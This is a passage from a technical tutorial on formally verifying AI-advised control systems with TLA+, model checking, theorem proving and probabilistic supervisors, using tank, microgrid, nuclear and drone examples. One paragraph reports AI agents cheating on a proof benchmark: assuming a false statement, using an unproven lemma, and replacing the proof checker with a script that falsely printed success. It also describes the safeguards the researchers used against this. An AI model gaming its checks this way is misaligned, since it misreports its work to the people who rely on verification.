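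With the 7 restored and the freshness test `age <= 2` deleted, `NoOverflow` still holds because the gate rejects all advice above level 7. `StaleMeansFallback` fails after 12 states. The advisor sends a valid rate in the first cycle and sends nothing afterward, and the gate uses that old rate again in the fourth cycle.

| Gate | `NoOverflow` | `StaleMeansFallback` |
|---|---|---|
| As designed | holds | holds |
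| Limit raised to 8 | fails after 16 states | holds |
| No freshness test | holds | fails after 12 states |
| Rejects all advice | holds | holds |

An engineer who had written down only the overflow property would have approved the gate with no freshness test. With that gate, the tank would stay nearly full indefinitely if the advisor crashed after suggesting 2, and could run dry if it crashed after suggesting 0. The checker tests only the properties that someone has written down, so even a gate that makes the advisor useless can satisfy both properties, as the last row shows.

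Huang and colleagues made the same kind of mistake by accident. Their property required each command the drone executes to be newer than the one it executed before. TLC found a run in which the drone executed a default command and then a received command with the same timestamp, because the receiving step did not check timestamps. They added a check, but it compares a new command with the last one *received*, while the property concerns the last one *executed*. In the failing run the drone had received no earlier command, so whether the repair works depends on how the model treats the timestamp of a missing command. This is why engineers have to run the checker again after every repair.

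A pass also covers only the configuration that TLC searched. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports an error in a TLA+ specification of the MongoDB database. The specification let one transaction read through two routers with different timestamps, so the transaction could see data from two different moments. Earlier model checking had missed the error because the configuration contained only one router.

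Leaving out delays can have a similar effect. In *Improving system resilience through formal verification of transactive energy controls*, Ransil, Hammersley and O'Sullivan modelled a local power network that loses its outside supply and must find a price at which local supply meets demand. Without message delays, the pricing algorithm succeeded in all 1.57 million distinct states. When they let two of the customers respond only every other round, TLC found a run in which the price moved between 42 and 45 cents and never settled. They detected this with an added invariant that the algorithm never returns to an earlier state before it finishes, which turned a liveness question into a safety one.

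### State explosion

Each new variable multiplies the number of possible states, so models soon become too large to search. This is called *state explosion*. The table below shows how fast it happens with copies of the tank. The last column assumes the checker searches 10,000 states per second, which is about the speed Nasar and Csatár (2026) measured in *Formal validation for microgrid reliability based on TLA+* for large models on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

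| Independent tanks | Upper limit | Reachable states | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 | 629 | under a second |
| 2 | 12.96 million | 395,641 | 40 seconds |
| 3 | 46.7 billion | 249 million | 7 hours |
| 4 | 168 trillion | 157 billion | 6 months |

Real models grow less regularly. Huang and colleagues' drone model had 12.6 million distinct states, and TLC took 15 hours to search it on a 64-core machine. Raising the drone's initial health from 2 to 3 doubled the number of states and tripled the search time. Adding a third sensor increased the number of states by only 8 per cent, but the search took 48 hours.

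Splitting one of the drone's steps into two cut the number of states to 1.2 million, although smaller steps usually create more states. Huang and colleagues suggest that TLC merged states. This seems unlikely, because the number of reachable states depends on the model, not the checker. The split probably changed which runs the model allows. If so, checking the smaller model is not equivalent to checking the original.

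The easiest remedy is *abstraction*, leaving out differences that cannot affect the property. The tank model already does this by treating all invalid outputs as one value. Tanks also need to be in the same model only if they share something, such as a supply pipe. Checking two independent tanks separately takes 1,258 states instead of 395,641.

*Symmetry* helps when a model contains identical parts. If two tanks are identical, "the first is full and the second is empty" and "the first is empty and the second is full" are equivalent, so TLC can check just one of them. This reduces the two-tank model to 198,135 states. The reduction grows with the number of identical parts, but TLC can miss violations of liveness properties when it uses symmetry.

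### Apalache and TLAPS

Apalache, another model checker for TLA+, does not visit states one at a time. It translates a run of limited length into a set of constraints and passes them to a *solver*, a program that looks for values satisfying them all. For the gate with the limit of 8, the constraints for a run of 15 steps amount to this:

```
Init(s0) /\ Next(s0,s1) /\ ... /\ Next(s14,s15) /\ level(s15) > 9
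```

Here `s0` to `s15` are the 16 states of the run, and the values the solver finds for them are the counterexample. A solver can often handle far more states than TLC could list, but the result covers only runs up to the chosen length. With a limit of 10 steps, Apalache would report no error for this faulty gate.

Apalache can also check that an invariant is *inductive*, meaning that every permitted step preserves it. The solver starts from any state that satisfies the invariant, reachable or not, and looks for a single step that breaks it. If there is none, and the starting state satisfies the invariant, the invariant holds in runs of every length. For the tank, the inductive invariant is the stronger condition from the hand proof. With a constant `Cap` for the tank's capacity, it looks like this:

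```
Inv == /\ level \in 0..Cap
       /\ pump \in 0..2
       /\ turn = "plant" => level + pump <= Cap
```

The gate's test becomes `level <= Cap - 2`. TLC can check this model only for one capacity at a time, and a capacity of 9,000 would need about a thousand times as many states as a capacity of 9. The TLA+ Proof System (TLAPS) can check a proof for every capacity of at least 2:

```
THEOREM Spec => [](level <= Cap)
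  <1>1. Init => Inv
  <1>2. Inv /\ [Next]_vars => Inv'
  <1>3. Inv => level <= Cap
  <1>4. QED BY <1>1, <1>2, <1>3, PTL DEF Spec
```

Steps `<1>1` to `<1>3` each need their own proof, which TLAPS passes to automatic provers. `PTL` stands for propositional temporal logic, which justifies going from "every step preserves `Inv`" to "`Inv` always holds". This takes little computer time, but a human or an AI has to find `Inv`. It makes sense to use TLC first to discard false candidates.

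### A microgrid in TLA+

Nasar and Csatár's study is one of the few that apply TLA+ to a physical control system. They modelled a 25-kilovolt microgrid, a small network that can run on its own or connected to the main grid. It has six energy sources (two solar arrays, a combined heat and power plant and three batteries) and supplies four loads in order of priority. The main safety requirement is that the margin, supply minus demand, is never negative. They ran TLC on six scenarios. They doubled all power values to avoid fractions, so a margin of 28 means 14 megavolt-amperes (MVA).

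| Scenario | Supply | Demand | Margin | States | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3,332 | 8 |
| All sources, all loads | 60 | 32 | +28 | 1,791,140 | 171 |
| Main grid only, all loads | 30 | 32 | −2 | 42,081 | 16 |
| Local sources only, all loads | 30 | 32 | −2 | 1,166,530 | 112 |
| Local sources only, one load off | 30 | 24 | +6 | 568,891 | 57 |
| Main grid only, one load off | 30 | 24 | +6 | 20,489 | 5 |

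In the attack scenarios the margin is −2, which violates the requirement, so TLC found a failure there. Nasar and Csatár nonetheless say that the result amounts to "mathematically proving correctness" in both the normal scenario and the attack scenarios. They also write that the limits on the margin held in all six scenarios, which contradicts their table.

The intended attack is false data that makes demand look higher than it is, but the scenarios in the table don't test this. Demand in the two failing scenarios is the same as in the normal one, and the shortage comes from switching off half the supply. Each margin is the difference between two inputs, so calculating it doesn't require a model checker. TLC adds a search through the orders in which the sources and loads can act, which accounts for many of the states.

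One input also appears to be wrong. The fourth load is rated at 5 MVA, so its doubled value should be 10, but the scenario table lists 8. With 10, the normal margin would be 26 and the failing margins would be −4. TLC cannot detect an error like this because it takes the inputs as given.

The power levels are coarse, with solar arrays either off or at full output, the heat and power plant on or off, and batteries charging or discharging. These levels are enough to find the lowest margin, which occurs when sources are off, but not to check a controller that acts at levels in between. Similarly, a tank model with only the levels 0 and 9 could not distinguish a gate limit of 7 from one of 8.

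Nasar and Csatár acknowledge that they studied a single network layout, left out communication delays and changes in voltage or frequency, and did not test on hardware. Their claim to have proved correctness is not justified, even for the model. They do show that a microgrid model of this size is practical to check. They estimate that 16 gigabytes of memory limits TLC to about 2 million states, but this may reflect their setup, because TLC can keep much of its data on disk.

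### The record in Finnish nuclear plants

The best evidence that model checking finds real errors in control systems comes from VTT, a Finnish research centre that has checked nuclear control logic since 2008. VTT uses the model checker NuSMV instead of TLC, but the method is much the same. By 2020, its work had found 66 confirmed design issues in instrumentation and control (I&C) logic, according to Pakonen's *Model-checking I&C logics* (2021). The issues came from the new Olkiluoto 3 reactor, the replacement of control systems at two reactors in Loviisa, and the plans for the Hanhikivi 1 reactor.

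The later paper *Oops! Examples of I&C design issues detected with model checking* (Pakonen, 2021) classifies these issues in a table. An issue can appear in several rows.

| Feature | Issues |
|---|---|
| Spurious actuation | 22 |
| Exact timing of events | 21 |
| Ill-timed or ill-advised human action | 19 |
| Physically unlikely measurements | 14 |
| Handling of invalid signals | 6 |
| Logic permanently frozen | 5 |

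Most of these designs had already been through conventional checks such as testing. One issue involved only two logic blocks, which the designers had used in several functions. A safety function was supposed to start when a condition became true and run for up to a minute. If the condition came on briefly, then came on and stayed on exactly one minute later, the function gave one very short pulse and never started properly. Testers would have to hit that exact moment to find the problem, but a model checker tries every moment.

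In another design, an operator could switch off one of several redundant channels for maintenance, and a signal then blocked the same action on the others. The signal took one cycle to arrive, so operators who turned all the switches in the same cycle could switch off every channel. Pakonen reports that the model has 2.2 × 10²⁴ reachable states. TLC would need about 7 trillion years at 10,000 states a second, but NuSMV took 1.9 seconds because it represents large sets of states as single formulas. NuSMV's method could not handle some models, so for those VTT searched only runs of limited length. Seven of the 66 issues came from such searches, none of which took longer than 2.3 seconds.

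The properties were often simple. 31 of the issues were found by checking properties that follow three short patterns: "`p` never happens", "whenever `p` holds, so does `q`", and a rule about what must follow in the next cycle. Two issues were found by checking properties of the form "it is always possible to get back to `p`", which can reveal frozen logic. Properties of this form cannot be written directly in TLA+, because its formulas describe what happens in a run and not what else could have happened.

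The 14 issues with physically unlikely measurements arose because VTT leaves the plant out of the model and lets every measurement take any value at any time. In one counterexample, a variable drops from above 10 to below 8 within a single cycle, so a function that should start when the variable is between those values never starts. VTT considered this very unlikely in the real process. The approach does not miss errors that more realistic measurements would reveal, but somebody has to decide which reported failures could happen.

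Pakonen judges that the possible effects ranged from a failed periodic test to the loss of a safety function. The work led to design changes in two systems at Loviisa. The Finnish nuclear regulator has said that some of the defects might have been impractical to find in a test field or simulator. The counts are VTT's own, and the papers include no count of the errors the method missed. Pakonen's doctoral thesis, *Practical solutions for the model-checking of fault-tolerant instrumentation and control system logics* (2025), gives a later total of over a hundred, though this includes railway projects.

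### AI systems that write models and proofs

Writing the model and finding the inductive invariant require expertise that few people have, so researchers have tested whether AI systems can do either. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models from mid-2025 on writing TLA+ models of existing programs. It checked whether each result was valid TLA+, ran in TLC, matched recordings of the real program, and satisfied the expected properties.

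The language models did well on a spinlock, a simple lock that makes a waiting program keep trying until it succeeds. All four wrote valid TLA+ models that TLC could run, and these correctly covered between 80 and 100 per cent of the program's recorded actions. They did much worse on Etcd Raft, which keeps copies of data consistent across several computers. When they were given only the code and instructions, only Claude Sonnet 4 produced a model that reached the comparison with the real program, and that model scored 7.69 per cent. With a tool that translates code statement by statement, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 15.38 per cent.

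The second of those models satisfied 92 per cent of the expected properties, though it matched little of the program. A model can pass nearly every check and still describe the wrong system, so TLC's output alone would have badly misled an engineer.

The language models often wrote mathematical symbols where TLA+ tools expect plain text, mixed in Python, or left constants out of the configuration file. The TLA+ models they wrote violated 8.3 per cent of the safety properties but 41.9 per cent of the liveness properties, often because a fairness assumption was missing or wrong. These results are more than a year old, and current systems are probably better. By late 2026, some of the specifications in TLAPS-Bench came from Specula, a tool that derives TLA+ models from code.

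TLAPS-Bench tests whether an AI agent, given a specification and a property, can find the invariants and write a proof that TLAPS accepts. The agent can also succeed by finding a genuine counterexample. The benchmark has 265 properties. Cheng and colleagues tested four OpenAI models on 70 of the harder ones, giving each model three attempts at every property.

| Model, at its highest effort setting | Properties proved | Share | Cost of all runs |
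|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31 | 44.3% | $329 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 | 42.9% | $1,086 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15 | 21.4% | $5,602 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7 | 10.0% | $31 |

GPT-6.1 Sol's proofs averaged about 500 lines and cost about $11 per property proved. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra proved all 15 properties, including liveness properties, of a protocol that keeps processors' memory caches consistent. Neither could prove that Wildfire, another such protocol, implements its more abstract specification.

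Syntax errors were rare in the failed attempts. In 1,455 failed attempts the proof was incomplete, usually because the agent had not found a strong enough invariant or had not connected its intermediate results to the goal. In another 537 the agent gave the whole problem to the automatic provers without breaking it into smaller parts. A good choice of invariant mattered more than effort. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote about 13,000 lines on two properties of ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers, and proved neither. GPT-6 Astra proved both after it found a way to treat votes and messages in transit as the same kind of support for a leader.

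Some agents cheated. One assumed a false statement, from which anything can be proved. Another used a lemma without proving it, and a third replaced the proof checker with a script that printed "All 214 obligations proved." Cheng and colleagues' system blocks this by keeping the specification and the property read-only and checking the final proof with a fresh copy of the tools.

An engineer could use the same precautions for the tank and let an AI write the proof, because TLAPS would reject an invalid one. A human needs to read any model or property the AI writes, because a proof can be valid even if the model is wrong. Human-written specifications need the same care. Cheng and colleagues found 46 problems in the ones they collected. They also had to rewrite part of the MongoDB specification to avoid a bug in TLAPS.

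## Time, physical motion and probability

The tank model measures time in cycles and water in whole units, and it describes which events can happen but not how likely they are. This is enough for TLC to check all the properties covered so far directly. They concern order (the gate acts before the plant), modes (stale advice puts the system in fallback), permissions (only the gate changes the pump) and counts with a fixed maximum (control returns after three good cycles).

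An engineer can model a deadline of 600 milliseconds by adding a clock as another variable. Physical motion and probability need other methods. A model that moves in whole-number steps cannot show that two aircraft stay 30 metres apart at every instant, and TLA+ cannot express the requirement that the chance of an overflow is below one in a thousand.

| Method | How it represents the system | A question it can settle | Main limit |
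|---|---|---|---|
| TLA+ | Discrete steps | Does only the gate change the pump? | No durations |
| TLA+ with a clock variable | Discrete steps, time in whole ticks | Does the pump stop within 6 ticks of a high level? | Shorter ticks mean more states |
| Timed automata (UPPAAL) | Discrete states, clocks with real-number values | Does the pump stop within 0.6 seconds, whatever the exact timing? | Only the clocks change continuously |
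| Signal temporal logic | Measurements over time, recorded or simulated | Did the level stay below 9 in this run, and by how much? | Usually covers only the runs examined |
| Differential dynamic logic | Programs that contain differential equations | Do two aircraft stay 30 metres apart at every instant? | A human usually has to guide the proof |
| Probabilistic methods | Steps with known probabilities | Is the chance of an overflow within an hour below 0.1 per cent? | The probabilities have to be right |

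Engineers mostly use signal temporal logic for testing. Checking a formula such as `always[0,60] (level <= 9)` against one recorded minute shows whether the level stayed within the limit and by what margin. If the highest level in that minute was 8.6, the margin is 0.4. A test program can then look for inputs that shrink the margin until it becomes negative.

### Clocks in TLA+

In *Real-Time Model Checking is Really Simple* (2005), Lamport argues that engineers seldom need a special language for deadlines. They can add a variable `now` for the current time, an action `Tick` that increases it, and timers that express the deadlines. In a note on the longer report, *Real Time is Really Simple* (2005), Lamport recalls that a journal rejected it because it contained too few new ideas.

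For the tank, two timers are enough, and the model can do without `now`:

```
Tick ==
  /\ wait > 0
  /\ wait' = wait - 1
  /\ high' = IF level > 7 /\ pump > 0 THEN high + 1 ELSE high
  /\ UNCHANGED <<level, advice, age, pump, mode, turn>>
```

The timer `wait` holds the number of ticks left in the current turn. The part that hands over the turn also sets `wait`, to 4 for the advisor, 2 for the gate and 4 for the plant. The timer `high` counts the ticks for which the pump has kept running with the level above 7, and the gate's step resets it to 0.

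The condition `wait > 0` enforces the deadlines indirectly. When `wait` reaches 0, time cannot pass until the part whose turn it is acts. The engineer stops an action from happening too early by putting a condition on the action itself. For example, adding `wait <= 3` to `Plant` would make the plant's turn last at least one tick.

The limits on each turn are assumptions, and TLC checks what follows from them. Here `[](high <= 6)` holds and `[](high <= 5)` fails. In the counterexample, the plant's step raises the level to 8 with the pump at 2, the advisor takes 4 ticks, and the gate takes 2 more to stop the pump.

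A variable like `now` would grow forever, so the model would have infinitely many states. *How to approach modelling time?* (2024), a page in the TLA+ documentation, therefore recommends timers that count down to zero. In *How to model check this "real-time" spec?*, Stephan suggests telling TLC to ignore states beyond a maximum time, but then the result covers only runs up to that time. Lamport has TLC treat two states as the same if they differ only in absolute time, which covers runs of any length.

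A clock also creates a new way to pass a check for the wrong reason. Suppose an engineer adds `wait > 0` to `Gate` as well. If the gate has not acted after 2 ticks, neither `Gate` nor `Tick` is possible, so the run stops and no deadline is missed. Stephan diagnosed a similar fault in another user's model, where TLC had correctly reported a *deadlock*, a state from which no step is possible. The fault is harder to notice if other events keep happening while the clock is stopped. Lamport therefore recommends checking that every finite run can continue in a way that lets time increase without limit, and explains how to do this in TLC.

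Lamport points out in a mailing-list message, *TLC and RealTime*, that many systems with timeouts can be modelled without a clock. If a timeout only keeps the system from waiting forever, the model can let it happen at any moment. The branch of `Advisor` that sends nothing already works this way. A clock is necessary only when something has to happen within a specific time.

Shorter ticks mean larger timer values. With ticks of 10 milliseconds instead of 100, `wait` would start as high as 40 and `high` could reach 60. UPPAAL avoids this growth by using clocks that take real-number values. Vaandrager's *A First Introduction to Uppaal* describes it as a tool for modelling a system as states and transitions, with timing, and then simulating and analysing the model. *Model Checking Real-Time Systems* explains that a checker can search such a model, even though its clocks have infinitely many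 possible values, by grouping those values into regions, and in practice into larger groups called zones. The same chapter notes that some questions have no general algorithm, including whether every timed run of one model is also a run of another, which an engineer would ask when comparing a detailed model with a simpler one.

Lamport compared the two approaches in 2005. One test was Fischer's algorithm, which uses delays to keep threads from entering the same section of code at once. With six threads, UPPAAL took 135 seconds whatever the length of the delay. TLC took 29 seconds for a delay of 2 ticks but about two hours for a delay of 10. SMV, another model checker with no special support for time, took 62 seconds for the longer delay.

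The other test was an algorithm by which computers on a network agree on a leader. UPPAAL was usually much faster when messages arrived quickly. When a message could take twice as long to arrive as the interval between messages, UPPAAL ran out of memory, while TLC checked a network of three computers in four and a half minutes. Computers are faster now, but the reasons for the difference remain. TLC's running time depends on the number of ticks, while UPPAAL's depends on the ratios between the delays. Either tool could easily check a tank with two short timers.

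### Sensor delay in the tank

A real pump keeps running during the 6 ticks that the advisor and the gate can take. If the sensor measures the level before the advisor's turn, the reading is out of date by the time the gate uses it. The simplest way to model this is to round the delay up to a whole cycle. A new variable `reading` starts at 0, and the plant's step stores the old level in it:

```
reading' = level
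```

The gate now tests `reading <= 7` instead of `level <= 7`, and the tank can overflow in five cycles:

| Cycle | Level | Reading | Gate's decision | Demand | Level after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | accept 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | accept 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | accept 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | accept 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | accept 2 | 0 | 10 |

The sensor works perfectly in this run. In the fifth cycle it reports 6, which was the correct level one cycle earlier. A threshold of 6 fails in the same run, but a threshold of 5 is safe. The proof uses this inductive invariant:

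```
DelayInv == /\ level <= 9
            /\ level <= reading + 2
```

At the start, the level and the reading are both 0, so the invariant holds. Suppose it holds at the beginning of some cycle. If the reading is 5 or less, the level is at most 7 by the second line. The pump adds at most 2, so the level ends the cycle at 9 or below. If the reading is above 5, the gate sets the pump to 0, so the level stays at 9 or below. In both cases, the first line holds at the start of the next cycle. The second line also holds then, because the new reading is the old level and the pump has added at most 2 to that level.

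This argument covers one whole cycle at a time. To check it step by step in Apalache or TLAPS, the engineer has to add the conditions in `Inv`, the invariant for the tank without delay.

If the reading is *k* cycles old, the pump may have added 2*k* units since the measurement, and it may add 2 more before the gate's next decision. The highest safe threshold is therefore 9 − 2(*k* + 1), which is 7 with no delay, 5 for one cycle, 3 for two and 1 for three. For four cycles it is −1, so the gate would have to reject all advice.

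Even one cycle of delay makes the level vary more. With a steady demand of 1 and constant suggestions of 2, the original gate makes the level alternate between 7 and 8. With one cycle of delay and a threshold of 5, the level swings between 4 and 7 because the gate reacts to each change late.

The gate can recover much of this loss by using its last command. Since the reading, the level can have risen by at most the last pump rate, which is still in the variable `pump` when the gate acts, so the gate can test `reading + pump <= 7`. With the same demand and advice, the level then alternates between 6 and 7. However, the proof now depends on the pump never delivering more than the gate last commanded, so a pump that sticks at full power could cause an overflow even if it later responded correctly to the gate.

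The tank is an easy case of continuous motion. During a cycle, the level can't exceed its starting value plus everything the pump adds, so a proof about the end of each cycle also covers the moments in between. Aircraft are harder because a braking command slows them gradually, while the distance to other aircraft keeps shrinking.

### NASA's proof rule for runtime assurance

Slagel, White and colleagues (2024) give a general rule for proving that a Simplex system with continuous motion is safe in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*. They proved the rule in PVS, an interactive theorem prover, using differential dynamic logic. A typical statement in this logic is that a property holds at the end of every run of a program. The program can include motion that follows differential equations and may stop at any instant, so the statement covers the whole motion.

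The rule uses three conditions. *S* is the safety property. *M* is the condition that the gate monitors, and the AI stays in control while *M* holds. *G* is the handover condition, which describes states from which the fallback controller can keep the system safe. The gate checks *M* at least once every τ seconds, so *M* may have been false for up to that long before the gate reacts. To prove that *S* always holds, an engineer has to prove three premises:

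1. At the start, *S* holds, and so does *M* or *G*.
2. If the AI takes control in a safe state where *M* holds, *S* stays true until the gate's next check, and at that check *M* or *G* holds.
3. From any state where *G* holds, *S* stays true for as long as the fallback controller runs.

The first premise allows the system to start under either controller. For the tank, *S* is a level of at most 9 and *M* is a level of at most 7. Both hold when the tank is empty.

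The second premise is the only one that involves the AI, and its proof can use only physical limits, such as the pump's top rate or an aircraft's top speed. If the tank's level is at most 7 at one check, it is at most 9 at the next, whatever the advisor suggested. *M* has to allow for this rise, so the safe threshold depends on how often the gate checks.

The third premise concerns only the fallback controller. For the tank, *G* can be a level of at most 9, since every such level is recoverable.

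Together the premises cover every run. After a period under AI control, *M* or *G* holds at the gate's next check. If *M* holds, the AI continues and the second premise applies again. If *M* has failed, *G* holds, and the third premise guarantees safety under the fallback. If *M* later becomes true again, the system is still in a safe state, so the AI can take over under the second premise.

Slagel and colleagues print the second premise with only *S* as its starting assumption. Their notation normally includes a run with no steps, so this version would require *M* or *G* to hold in every safe state. This holds for the tank but not for a fast aircraft just outside the minimum distance. Adding *M* to the assumption, as in the list above, removes the problem, and the argument still works.

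A companion paper, *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues, applies the rule to drones, or unmanned aircraft systems (UAS). It also adds a rule for designs in which the gate monitors the fallback controller and returns control to the AI when a second condition, *N*, fails. This rule has a fourth premise, that *M* holds whenever *N* is false, so that the AI never regains control in a state where the gate would immediately take control away again.

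A further rule shows that from any state where *M* has failed, *some* run of the system reaches a state where *M* holds again. This is weaker than the liveness properties in a TLA+ model, because it establishes that recovery is possible, not that it will happen.

### Keeping a safe distance

In one of Slagel and colleagues' examples, an AI flies a drone behind another drone, and the gate makes it brake if it gets too close. Suppose both drones fly at between 10 and 20 metres per second, the follower can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and the gate checks the gap every 0.5 seconds. The gap must stay above 30 metres. The engineer needs to know how large the gap must be at each check for the AI to stay in control.

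In the worst case, the follower flies at 20 metres per second and the leader at 10, so the gap shrinks by 10 metres every second. Three distances add up:

| Reason | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Required gap | | 30 m |
| Time until the next check | 10 × 0.5 | 5 m |
| Braking from 20 to 10 metres per second | 10² / (2 × 2) | 25 m |
| Total | | 60 m |

*M* is therefore a gap of more than 60 metres. For *G*, the gap has to exceed 30 metres plus the distance that the follower will lose while braking from its current speed *v*:

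```
gap > 30 + (v - 10)^2 / 4
```

The first premise holds if the drones start more than 60 metres apart. The second holds because the gap shrinks by at most 5 metres between checks, so a gap of more than 60 metres is still above 55 metres at the next check. A gap above 55 metres satisfies *S*, and it satisfies *G* even at the top speed of 20 metres per second.

The third premise requires reasoning about continuous motion. While the follower brakes, the gap shrinks at a rate of at most *v* − 10. The term (*v* − 10)²/4 shrinks at exactly *v* − 10, because the speed falls by 2 metres per second every second. The gap minus this term therefore never decreases. This difference was above 30 at the handover, so the gap stays above 30. Once the follower slows to 10 metres per second, it is no faster than the leader, and the gap stops shrinking. The proof doesn't calculate the drones' positions over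 time, which is useful because the leader's speed may vary unpredictably.

The threshold formula in the draft of the NASA paper gives 54.75 metres for these numbers, which is too small. If the gap were 55 metres at a check, the AI would stay in control, and the gap could shrink by 5 metres before the next check. Braking would then use another 25 metres, leaving only 25. The formula in effect treats the follower as already braking during the half-second before the gate reacts, so the threshold wrongly gets smaller when the gate checks less often. The draft's handover condition is also wrong, because it compares a position with a time.

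PVS checks every step of a proof, so the PVS files presumably contain a different formula or a different model from the printed text. An engineer should consult the files or the published version before using the threshold. Slagel and colleagues also require the interval between checks to be no longer than the braking time, which is 5 seconds here, and say they found this requirement while attempting the proof. The derivation above does not need it, because a longer interval raises the threshold.

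Two drones flying towards each other need far more space. In Slagel and colleagues' second example, the fallback moves the drone sideways until the other has passed. A drone accelerating at 2 metres per second squared takes about 5.5 seconds to move 30 metres sideways. The gate may need another 0.5 seconds to react, and two drones each flying at 20 metres per second approach each other at 40 metres per second. The fallback therefore has to start when they are about 269 metres apart, including the required 30 metres.

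The 60-metre threshold depends on the leader never flying slower than 10 metres per second. A car in front can brake to a stop, so it needs a different formula. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, use this one from an established set of safety rules for self-driving cars:

```
v*r + a*r^2/2 + (v + a*r)^2/(2*b) - u^2/(2*B)
```

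The rear car travels at speed `v` and may accelerate at `a` during its response time `r`. It then brakes gently at `b`, while the front car, at speed `u`, may brake hard at `B`. With both cars travelling at 20 metres per second, `r` = 0.5 seconds, `a` = `b` = 2 metres per second squared and `B` = 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 95.5 metres. That distance is just enough to prevent a collision and includes no extra margin.

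Eberhart and colleagues also prove the safety of a design with two fallbacks for a car that has to pull over. The first brings the car to its stopping place without a collision, provided that other cars keep a constant speed. If another car changes speed, the design switches to the second, which gives up on reaching the stopping place and only avoids collisions. They prove the whole design safe by combining the proofs for the two fallbacks.

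### Safety with a stated probability

All these proofs rely on firm limits, such as a top speed or a maximum pump rate. Wind and electrical noise often have no firm limit, and in those cases an engineer can show only that an accident is unlikely.

Probabilities can also settle questions that a TLA+ model leaves open. In the tank model, for example, a tank at level 8 may never drain. If demand in each cycle is 1 with probability one half, independently of other cycles, the chance that the level is still 8 after ten cycles of fallback is 1 in 1,024. A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM can calculate such probabilities for larger models.

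The usual approach is to assign probabilities only to the noise and to treat the AI's suggestions as arbitrary, as the TLA+ model does.

*Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) describes a Simplex-like design that limits the probability of violating a safety property. The engineer chooses the highest acceptable probability of a violation within a fixed period. The gate, called the supervisor, accepts the AI's command only if the total risk stays within that limit. Otherwise it uses the fallback controller, called the safety advisor.

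Before operation, the method divides the possible states of the plant into a grid of cells and calculates the risk for each cell, working backwards from the end of the period. If `n` steps remain, the calculation is roughly:

```
risk(x, 0)   = 1 if x violates the property, otherwise 0
risk(x, n+1) = 1 if x violates the property, otherwise
               the minimum over commands u of
               the sum over next cells y of  P(y | x, u) * risk(y, n)
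```

Here `P(y | x, u)` is the probability of moving from cell `x` to cell `y` under command `u`. In each cell, the fallback uses the command that gives the minimum. The full method also corrects for the difference between the grid and the real plant. It can count a cell as unsafe if any real state close enough to it violates the property.

During operation, the gate first checks that the grid would remain a good enough approximation after the AI's command. It then estimates the total risk:

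```
total risk = 1 - (chance of staying safe so far)
               * (chance of staying safe from here on)
```

The second chance assumes that the gate accepts this command and then uses the fallback until the end of the period. The first chance is the product of the chances at every step already taken. It includes past risks that did no harm because ignoring them would break the guarantee. A gate that allowed a risk of 0.1 per cent at each of 600 steps would allow a total risk of about 45 per cent.

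The gate therefore has a limited risk budget. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent and the AI proposes a command with a future risk of 0.6 per cent. The gate would accept it at the first step. After five steps with a risk of 0.1 per cent each, the total would be about 1.1 per cent, so the gate would reject the same command.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on a simulated electric motor. The motor had to keep its current and speed within set ranges for seven minutes, with a narrower speed range once the speed came close to the middle of the permitted range. They trained an AI controller by reinforcement learning and set the risk limit at 0.1 per cent. In 100,000 simulated runs, the AI alone violated the property every time. With the gate and the fallback, no run violated it, and the gate accepted 84.73 per cent of the AI's commands. The gate took an average of 0.38 milliseconds per decision,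 within a control cycle of 20 milliseconds.

The guarantee seems cautious. If 100,000 runs produce no violation, the true rate is very probably below 0.003 per cent, far less than the limit. However, the simulation used the same noise as the calculation, so it did not test whether a real motor's noise is similar.

The grid limits the method to small systems. The motor has two state variables, and dividing each into 40 parts gives 1,600 cells. Six variables would give about 4 billion. A coarser grid is quicker to compute but gives a weaker guarantee. The method can sometimes use a simpler model with fewer variables, which reduces the number of cells.

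*Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2022) later tested the design on a real small drone following a ground vehicle. The drone had to stay within half a metre of the vehicle along each of two horizontal directions for one minute. The calculation allows for the worst possible movement by the vehicle, with acceleration up to 0.6 metres per second squared. The risk limit was 1 per cent for each direction, so the chance of a violation in at least one could be as high as 2 per cent.

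Zhong and colleagues first ran 100,000 simulations with random commands in place of an AI. The gate accepted about 70 per cent of the commands and no run violated the property, whereas every run without the gate did. In the physical test, they used an AI trained by reinforcement learning, and the gate accepted only 2.5 per cent of its commands in one direction and 8 per cent in the other. They explain that the AI performed worse than in simulation because the real drone differed from the model used for training.

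The drone met its safety requirements in the physical test, but the fallback controller did nearly all the flying. The test also provides little evidence about the 1 per cent limit, which applied to the simulations. A system with a 10 per cent chance of a violation in each one-minute flight would still complete nine flights out of ten without one. Supporting a 1 per cent limit with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 consecutive flights without a violation.

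## Why a controller can fail although its model was verified

The proof that the tank never overflows is about a model. It applies to the real tank only if everything the real system can do corresponds to some run of the model, and if a level of at most 9 in the model means that no water spills. Checking the model cannot establish either condition.

A model is dangerous if it leaves out runs that the real system can produce, because the model checker never examines those runs. Including impossible runs causes only false alarms.

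A correct theorem can leave a real plant unprotected in five main ways:

| Gap | Example in the tank |
|---|---|
| Wrong property | The proof limits the level to 9, but the tank has a crack at 8. |
| False assumption about the environment | Rain adds water that the model leaves out. |
| Abstraction that hides the fault | The model's numbers can be any size, but the processor's cannot. |
| Code that departs from the model | The programmer types `level <= 8` instead of `level <= 7`. |
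| Hardware, compiler or configuration that departs from the code | An installer connects the gate to another tank's level sensor. |

### The Taum Sauk reservoir

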